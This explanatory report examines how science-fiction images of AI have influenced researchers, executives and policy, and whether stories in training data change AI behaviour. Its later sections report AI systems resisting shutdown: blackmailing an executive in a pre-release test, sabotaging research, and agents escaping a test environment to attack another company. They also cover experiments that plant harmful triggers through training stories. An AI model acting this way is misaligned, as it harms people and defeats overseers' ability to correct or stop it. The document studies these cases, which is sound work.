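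*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) reports a search of 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The term "science fiction", or a variant of it, appeared in 83 papers. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, as when a study of film recommendations listed science fiction as a genre. The other 52 made up less than 1 percent of the total, and only ten of them concerned robots or AI.

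These 52 papers used fiction in very different ways. In one, designers wrote that "folding space" in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* gave them the idea for a technique for viewing distant parts of a large display together. Their statement and the technique's resemblance to folding space are good evidence that the novel influenced the design. A 2009 paper on disagreements between people and machines took its title from HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut. The study would have been the same with a different title, although the paper also used HAL to explain why disobedience matters. In another paper, science-fiction films were part of the findings. Researchers interviewed 22 people who had attended a Go match between a human and a machine, and most of them described such films when asked about AI.

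The count could easily be too low. The search would have missed a paper that mentioned the Terminator without using the words "science fiction", and researchers may leave their inspirations out of formal writing. Jordan and colleagues suspect that explicit references reflect only a fraction of the real influence, and planned interviews to find out. They found that 37 of the 52 papers appeared after 2010, but this is hard to interpret because they did not adjust for the growth of the conference.

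Researchers have also influenced films. Minsky advised the makers of *2001*, and Vinge was a novelist as well as a theorist, so a resemblance between a film and a research idea doesn't show which came first.

*A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to argue that literature influenced his life and work. Letters and notes from the time are better evidence than an interview, but one unusually well-read founder can't represent a whole field.

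### Tools and agents

AI experts disagree deeply about what advanced AI will be like, and films are one possible reason. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mainly researchers with papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses (about 10 percent). About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

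The answers formed two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, and each group's average answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

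| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

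The clusters are tendencies and do not divide the experts into two camps. Among the experts, 43 percent thought the risks were overstated and 77 percent thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 percent held both views if the same people answered both questions. The groups also differed much less about whether self-preservation would emerge than about whether an off switch would work.

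Many respondents did not know the arguments for concern. For instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Russell's coffee robot, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. According to the survey's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of it, which is too low. People who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that answer. The link was clearer for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform people. Only 15 percent of those who knew that subject thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

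Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Safety researchers, who know the terms and tend to worry, could also account for much of the correlation. There were no more than about ten of these researchers, and most came from the fellowship where Field was doing the research.

The survey had no questions about what respondents read or watched, so it cannot show whether fiction contributed to this division. Field mentions the Terminator only as a possible explanation, because public debate often presents a cartoon version of the safety arguments while the technical literature stays obscure. One respondent said the top misconception was that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". If films affect experts, it may be partly by making a serious argument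 look silly. But films show many obedient machines as well as rebellious ones, so they could supply examples for either cluster.

Field also used the survey to test persuasion, randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts. These included a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a sober argument by Russell, and a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of them, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so it could have missed a small effect. Experts who have thought about a subject for years probably don't change their minds after reading one five-minute text, but the test didn't measure whether films they saw as children had influenced them.

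### *Her* and the people who sell AI

Technology executives often name the fiction they admire. According to Nautilus, Bill Gates chose *Stranger in a Strange Land*, Google co-founder Sergey Brin *Snow Crash*, and Jeff Bezos Banks's Culture novels, in which very powerful AIs run much of society. Elon Musk named three of SpaceX's landing drones after Banks's starships. The drones' names are decoration, and a list of favourite books is weak evidence of influence, because millions of other readers loved the same books and never founded a company. Bezos and Musk also evidently didn't model their businesses on the Culture, since it is a society without money.

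OpenAI's voice assistant is a better test of whether a film influenced a company. On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could talk in a warm, playful voice and respond to a user's tone. Altman posted "her". Many listeners thought one of the voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who plays the AI Samantha in the film *Her*. Johansson said that Altman had asked her to voice the system in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied that it was an imitation. It said another actress had recorded the voice in the summer of 2023, before Altman first approached Johansson.

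The film probably prompted OpenAI to invite Johansson. Altman had publicly praised *Her* as prophetic about how people would use AI, and there are few other reasons to think of Johansson in particular. He later used the film's title to announce the product, which makes a coincidence hard to believe. Still, OpenAI might simply have wanted a famous and pleasant voice, and Johansson said Altman told her that hers would comfort people.

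It is much less clear that the film influenced Sky. If OpenAI's dates are right, the company cast the voice before it approached Johansson. The *Washington Post*, which examined documents and spoke to the agent of the actress who voiced Sky, reported that the casting call had not asked for a voice like Johansson's. A casting director could still have had the film in mind without writing it down. OpenAI could also have decided to build a talking assistant without the film's influence, since Apple had released Siri two years before *Her* reached cinemas and speech is an obvious way to use a computer while cooking or driving.

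The comparison also hurt OpenAI. Without the film and Altman's post, fewer people might have listened for a resemblance, and the company might have kept the voice. Altman also left out the less pleasant part of the story, in which Samantha leaves the man who loves her.

Other company leaders have used fiction in 2025 and 2026 mostly to explain or advertise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opened his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation one question, it would be how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei used the scene to introduce the idea that humanity faces a dangerous passage. In the same essay, he criticises people whose warnings about AI sounded like religion or science fiction. The film helps to explain his view, but his arguments about biological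 weapons, jobs and the misuse of power don't depend on it.

Musk told an investment forum in Saudi Arabia in May 2025 that everyone would want a personal robot, like their own C-3PO or R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. He was promoting a product, since his company Tesla was developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. With this comparison, he invited customers to expect a loyal companion before the robot could do most household jobs. *Star Wars* might also have influenced the design, because Optimus has two arms, two legs and a head, as C-3PO does. The usual engineering explanation for this shape is that stairs, tools and door handles suit human bodies. Both explanations could be true, and we would need records of early design meetings to know how much each influence mattered.

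In August 2025, the day before GPT-5's release, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. The company had already built the model, and the picture gave no information about how it worked, so this is the clearest example among these references of an image used as decoration.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

On Saturday, June 4, 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. TWZ's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* links to the Reagan Library's list of films he saw at Camp David, where he watched it. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, Reagan recounted the plot at length the following Wednesday at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks. He asked General John Vessey, the country's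 top military officer, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey answered that the problem was "much worse than you think".

According to Kaplan, the question set off a series of memos, studies and meetings. They ended on September 17, 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting government communications and computers. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of the work.

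*National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft of the directive. In a covering note dated September 7, an official wrote that a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question. Its draft added computers, which the official thought changed the policy's scope significantly. This fits Kaplan's account, since the film is about someone breaking into a computer.

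But the note describes the work as revising an existing policy and doesn't mention the film. There were also good reasons to add computers apart from the film. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. According to Kaplan, by the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency officials knew that the Soviet Union was penetrating American communications, and the NSA had set up a centre for computer security. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's answer and later drafted the directive, had once worked at the NSA and knew these weaknesses well. Congress was interested too. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, found the directive in line with the main recommendations of a House subcommittee on computer security. In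 the summer of 1983, the press also reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers.

The film may also have put pressure on officials through the press. *Is this a game, or is it real?* cites the historian Stephanie Schulte, who found that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen. Most likely, the film got a president's attention and brought the policy forward, while specialists who had worried about the problem for years decided the policy's content.

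One of those specialists, Ware, had also helped with the film. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked him whether a hacker could plausibly reach a military computer by telephone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. Through the film, his warning reached the president sixteen years after he first published it.

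*WarGames* is the strongest case of a film about AI influencing a government, but it is weak evidence that images of AI have done so. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) points out that the film is about an artificial intelligence as well as a hacker. The directive that followed, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), addresses only the hacking. It lists foreign spies, terrorists and criminals who break into systems as threats, and doesn't mention a computer that acts on its own or misunderstands its task.

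Civil-liberties advocates objected to the directive because it gave a spy agency so much authority over computers inside the country, and Congress soon passed a law that took much of that authority away.

### A submarine, a president and an executive order

In October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, and that it had added to his concern about AI. In the opening minutes of the film, an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

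Reed's account is first-hand and dates from the time, so it is better evidence than most stories of this kind. But Reed said the film added to a worry Biden already had. In the same report, he said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard how convincingly AI could clone a voice. Biden had also met AI executives and researchers that spring and early summer. On July 21, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order.

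The order required companies to report safety tests of the most powerful models to the government, and also covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs. The reporting rules could reflect fear of a dangerous machine, but they could equally reflect experts' warnings, and nothing in the order clearly comes from the film. The film may have made Biden more determined, but there is no good evidence that he would have signed a different order without it.

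### Terminators at the Pentagon

Military officials also refer to films. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* calls these references "rhetorical repertoires", stories that American defence officials use to explain what is at stake. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest American officer, called the question of whether to let machines kill on their own the "Terminator conundrum". The Pentagon had already answered part of that question in 2012 with a directive that required weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Selva's phrase can't have caused that directive, though it helped to explain the problem to people who would never read the directive. The film itself might have influenced the officials who wrote the directive, but so might the laws of war and the fear that a malfunctioning weapon would kill their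 own soldiers.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is more worried that officials who picture AI in war as a world of Terminators may overlook duller uses, such as sorting data, analysing intelligence and helping commanders decide. This is plausible, because a bad recommendation on a screen can get people killed without any robot. But the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in 2017, a year after Selva's remark. Film references evidently didn't stop officials from pursuing the duller uses, although they may have kept the public from discussing these uses. Their effect seems limited even outside government, since Young and Carpenter found that calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not generally increase opposition.

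In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare AI ethics principles from expert groups in China and the European Union. The Chinese principles encourage developers to work towards goals such as harmony and sharing, while the European ones set requirements that protect individuals from harm. Fung and Etienne attribute part of this difference to cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction in which rebels fight governments or companies that control people through technology. Cyberpunk became popular in the West while China was mostly closed to foreign culture.

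Their essay also offers other explanations, including Confucian philosophy, Europe's experience of totalitarian government, trust in the state and friendlier news coverage in China, but it does not measure how much fiction added to these. Japan also fits the theory badly. It has its own famous cyberpunk films, such as *Ghost in the Shell*, yet in a survey that Fung and Etienne cite, 65 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI had been good for society, compared with 37 percent in France. The texts overlap as well, since "safe and controllable" is one of the Chinese principles. The European emphasis on privacy and discrimination looks more like a response to history and existing law than to *Blade Runner*.

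### "Super Intelligence" becomes an official term

In September 2026 the American government began using "super intelligence", a term from AI theory, in the names of its initiatives. Axios reported that on September 25 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Four days later, according to the Associated Press, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". In early October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named an official to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

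An official title matters more than a joke about a film. A signed accord and a named official bring the idea of superintelligence closer to what Jasanoff calls a sociotechnical imaginary. The term might lead officials to plan for one enormous future mind, or help them get money and staff.

However, the titles are poor evidence that films or god-like images caused the policies. The voluntary accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which are ordinary methods of corporate oversight. In the American account of the dialogue, both governments had agreed to the term, and Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of it, but China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The term was probably not the reason for the talks, since China could take part while using a plainer name.

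The White House more likely took the term "Super Intelligence" from the AI industry than from films. Bostrom used it as the title of a widely read book in 2014, and by 2025 Meta had a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Officials who negotiate with such companies will pick up their vocabulary. They also had a recent reason to act, because OpenAI had reported in August that its own agents had probably attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July. Films may still have contributed, and an official who says "Super Intelligence" may well picture Skynet. But evidence of that influence would have to come from drafts, minutes or interviews that explain why the White House chose the term and whether it led anyone to propose a different policy.

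## Do stories about AI change how AI systems behave?

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, including film plots, novels, news reports and arguments about whether machines will turn on us. Experiments show that such text can change how a model behaves, but it is less clear how much of the bad behaviour in recent systems comes from fiction.

### How a model acquires a character

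While a language model learns to predict text, it also learns how characters of many kinds speak and act. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an AI assistant, and reward the answers they like. The model is still continuing text, but it now writes as one particular character, the assistant. Those conversations can't cover every situation, and in the ones they miss, the model may fill in the assistant's character from other text about AI. Many of the machines in that text lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off.

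*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, describes an early version of this idea. It calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Users had already coaxed chatbots into making threats. On this view, the threats showed that a model trained on all kinds of human writing can play unpleasant characters as well as pleasant ones, but they were not evidence of the model's own desires.

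In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that later training mostly selects and refines a character the model has already learned to write. They collect evidence for this idea, which they don't claim as their own. In one experiment they describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included only descriptions of this behaviour and no examples.

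Marks and colleagues give another example, involving Claude Opus 4. The researchers asked the model how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its "secret goal". The model added "making paperclips". The researchers' wording forced it to name some goal, so the answer doesn't show that it had one. But it is hard to see how training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips, and the model probably took the goal from discussions of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Marks and colleagues also name the Terminator and HAL as bad role models of this kind.

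The role models can also be real. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, became notorious for its outbursts, and people wrote about them at length. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) presents stories by 12 models, collected to trace how that persona passes from one model to another. For some of the stories, the only background instruction was "You are Sydney".

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. If the model also has aims of its own, as the drawing of the shoggoth with a smiling mask suggests, better stories about AI might improve the character without changing those aims.

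### A prophecy that might fulfil itself

Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, set out the worrying version of this idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that a model trained on text predicting bad goals for powerful AI becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Moore's law came true partly because chip companies acted on it, whereas this prophecy would fulfil itself through its effect on the model.

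The hypothesis is awkward for people who warn about AI, because a careful essay on deceptive machines might do as much harm as a film. Critics have told the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the dangers of superintelligence, to keep quiet for this reason. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Turner himself said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

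### Changing what a model learns about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared four models with 6.9 billion adjustable connection strengths each, far fewer than the largest commercial models have. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, along with text about menacing nonhuman characters such as HAL. For the other two, they added about 1 percent of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations to the ordinary text. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Both sets included mock research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and film plots.

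The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to its own values. About two-thirds of the situations resembled those in the invented documents, and the rest tested whether any effect carried over to new ones. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the results after further training as an assistant, when the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

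| Text about AI in training | Situations like those in the documents | New situations | Like those in the documents, after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary amount** | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| **Mostly removed** | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| **Extra text about badly behaved AI** | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| **Extra text about well-behaved AI** | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect that survived the later training, while bad examples had a much weaker effect. The bad examples raised the score from 45 to only 51 percent, about what random choice would give, and there was no rise in new situations. After assistant training, the model given extra bad examples behaved better than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may correct a behaviour more easily once the model has learned to represent it.

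Timing mattered, however. When the researchers added examples of badly behaved AI only in the last 1 percent of initial training, the model chose the bad action 74 percent of the time. After assistant training, it still did so 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Text about badly behaved AI can therefore worsen behavior even after assistant training, at least for a small model trained on a lot of it late in initial training.

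The experiment provides less evidence about films and novels, because the filter removed safety research and news together with science fiction, making it impossible to tell which of them mattered. Tice and colleagues did test fiction separately, by adding friendly AI characters to 5,219 public-domain stories, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the targeted documents. Most of a long story is plot and scenery, and Huck's companion rarely faces the sort of choice the test was about. The targeted documents also closely resembled many of the test questions, which probably made them look more effective than they would be elsewhere.

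All these scores come from multiple-choice questions, and the models were too weak to carry out a complicated plan. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run for each mixture. Still, the results give writers little reason to stop publishing warnings, since adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI.

### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic has made a stronger claim about fiction. In May 2026 it blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for blackmail by its model Claude Opus 4, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model often resorted to blackmail in a pre-release test. In the version retold in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned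 to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the model reads an invented company's email, which reveals that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model then threatens him.

The company's technical account is more careful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail: the training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model acted through software tools. With no relevant training to draw on, they argue, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. They think it "most likely"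 learned this from science fiction.

The researchers have some evidence for this. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This would make sense if safety training had improved the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI. Further training on tasks meant to make a model harmless also improved its behaviour, which the researchers take as evidence against the first two explanations. It is weaker evidence against the second, because those tasks did not include the other kinds of training that might have had a bad side effect.

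To replace the bad role models, the researchers then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on invented stories about admirable AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories whose characters handled difficult conversations calmly cut the rates of blackmail and other misconduct to between a third and three-quarters of the rates with the documents alone.

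This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause. Training without fiction also worked very well. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misconduct in three tests fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. A direct test of the cause would compare two large models, one trained with stories about evil AI and one without. The headlines in Ars Technica and The Next Web mention the fiction but not the gap in Anthropic's training, and without that gap the fiction might have had little effect.

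### Human characters count too

Stories with no AI in them can also change how an AI assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for help. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice just after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories in the training data, the rate in conversations with insults was 0.9 percent.

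The model copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant was more likely to bring up bees. The researchers did not test film characters, but if models are more likely to copy characters who resemble them, a polite and capable computer like HAL may be a worse influence than the Terminator, who has little in common with a chatbot.

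The researchers think their results may conflict with the persona selection model. The conflict may be small, because Marks and colleagues also expect the assistant to draw on human characters. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. But the researchers' results make it harder to blame fiction about AI in particular, since a model could learn to take revenge from office gossip or a family saga.

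### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. It had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Agents posted about their tasks, "my human" and the novelty of having an audience. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that some observers saw a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents.

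Some Moltbook posts that sounded like the start of a robot uprising were spam. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes 118 identical posts that read "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans" (karma is the site's word for points). Their irregular timing suggested that people were behind them.

The study used timing to separate agents from people, because an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals and a person intervenes at irregular times. It divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Five gaps of four hours give 0, while four gaps of one hour followed by one of 96 hours give 1.9. The study treated accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The score is only a clue, since a person can put spam on a timer and an agent may post irregularly in response to events.

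Human-influenced accounts produced much of the advertising and spam. The regular accounts wrote about a wider mix of technical, philosophical and social subjects, and their posts are the best candidates for something agents produced on their own. But people had shaped these posts too. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), each agent's owner writes files, including one called SOUL.md, that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), one such file states that the agent has "FULL autonomy" and should not wait for human input. Someone who saw only that agent's posts might have thought its independence developed spontaneously.

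People also got past the checks meant to keep them out and ran spam campaigns on the site. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of claims about identity on the site, did not verify that every account belonged to a machine. The busiest account in the study published 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of about one every three and a half minutes, day and night, which suggests that this account, at least, was run by a program.

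*Form Without Function* (2026) separates the influence of the agents' instructions from that of the underlying models. It attributes the amount of posting and spam to the instructions because both changed when the instructions did. The agents' flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities stayed the same, so these probably came from the models. If science fiction influenced the agents through their training, its effects would be among the traits that stayed the same, but owners who had seen the same films could just as easily have written science-fiction themes into the instructions.

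None of this supports the idea that a singularity had begun. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines, and activity on a discussion site doesn't show whether that is happening. The nearest of Vinge's four routes is the computer network that "wakes up", but the agents would have to achieve together something that none could manage alone. On Moltbook they hardly ever argued, and only about 1 percent of their connections were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. Observers who saw a liftoff were probably reacting to how much the posts sounded like science fiction.

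### Imitation, incentives or both

When an AI system behaves like a machine in a film, it may be imitating the film, or its training may have rewarded the behaviour. The system's own account of its reasons can't show which explanation is right. In Anthropic's blackmail test, a typical model wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to pursue the goal in its instructions. This reasoning fits the logic of instrumental convergence, but it also fits how a computer would talk in a film script.

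The two causes can also work together. Suppose a model in training tries a trick from a film once in a thousand attempts, the trick earns a high score, and each round of training raises the odds of using it by 50%. After about 17 rounds, the model uses the trick half the time. Without the film in its training data, it might have tried the trick by chance only once in a million attempts, and would have needed about 34 rounds to reach the same rate. In this invented case, removing the film delays the habit but does not prevent it, because training still rewards the trick.

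Experiments can help distinguish the causes. If the retailer's agent moves its work to another server before a shutdown, engineers could arrange for complaints to be counted while it is off and tell it so. If it still moves its work, it probably isn't doing so to keep the number of complaints low. Engineers could also replace a dramatic message about the shutdown with a dull maintenance notice. If the agent then doesn't move its work, imitation becomes the more likely explanation.

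If a model misbehaves because it imitates fiction, new stories may correct it, but if its training rewarded the misbehavior, the reward has to change. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flawed tests if its training encouraged that. The cause makes little difference to the victim. As Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023, once a chatbot can send email, it hardly matters whether it is only playing a character that acts for itself. A blackmail letter can ruin a marriage even if the model copied it from a film, and the agents that probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on real computers, whatever they had learned from fiction.

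## Has advanced AI taken the form that the images suggested?

The most capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are programs that run in data centres, often as thousands of copies at once. They don't look like the machines in films, and nobody can name the day they arrived. But the old fear of machines escaping their makers now has a real example. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers.

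| | What the images suggest | The record of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Body** | A face, a metal skeleton, one location | Software on servers; some systems control robots, but the best-known ones have no body |
| **Unity** | One mind with one will | Many copies of a few models, which sometimes work together |
| **Suddenness** | A break within hours or days | Fast improvement over several years, with no agreed turning point |
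| **Hostile motive** | Hatred, ambition or a wish to rule | No good evidence of hatred; serious harm from agents that were trying to pass a test |
| **Uniform competence** | Better than people at everything | Expert work in some fields, simple mistakes in others |
| **Escape from control** | Permanent, and followed by a war | Agents have escaped test environments for days at a time, but not for good in any known case |

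The images were most wrong in giving AI a body. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long Google DeepMind study of how AI might pass from human level to superintelligence, leaves out forecasts about robots. A system without a body could still get physical work done. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible group of agents that sets its own objectives and gives physical tasks to people.

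Real systems are also much more uneven than HAL or Skynet. Tomašev and colleagues noted that a model could reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. According to Genewein and colleagues, by 2026 AI had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet when investigators used AI models to analyse the July attack, the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the models. One investigator called the analysis "very credulous", according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

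### How sudden has it been?

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one index of AI capability. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. Epoch had earlier found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Progress therefore sped up once and has since been fairly steady. It has been fast, but without a sudden jump over hours or days.

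But a smooth index can hide abrupt changes, because it averages many abilities. A small gain in one of them may be enough to make a system useful or dangerous in a new way. The index also can't show whether a feedback loop of the kind Good described is about to start driving progress.

AI companies report that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

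Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong such a loop would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself. They ask by what percentage the pace of new discoveries rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and the number of researchers and computers stays the same. That percentage, which is the power of x in the growth equations behind the mathematical singularity, must be greater than 1.

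In their basic model, the percentage has two parts. Better algorithms directly make the next discovery easier or harder, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with research:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research).

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 percent gain in algorithms makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8 percent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the acceleration dies away. If a 1 percent gain in capability sped up research by 1.4 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and the loop would sustain itself. These numbers are invented, but they show why AI can speed up research a great deal without setting off an explosion.

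Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would sustain itself if each point on Epoch's index made that research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent. If the index rises 14 points a year, a gain of 9 percent per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a gain of 15 percent would make it about seven times as productive. The loop so far seems too weak to sustain itself, but they find that it has been getting stronger.

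They call the calculation tentative, and it relies partly on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of them write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". But a shortage of data, computing power or experiments could slow progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an AI researcher expects such friction to keep progress closer to a straight line, because more agents working on a problem also produce more waste and repetition.

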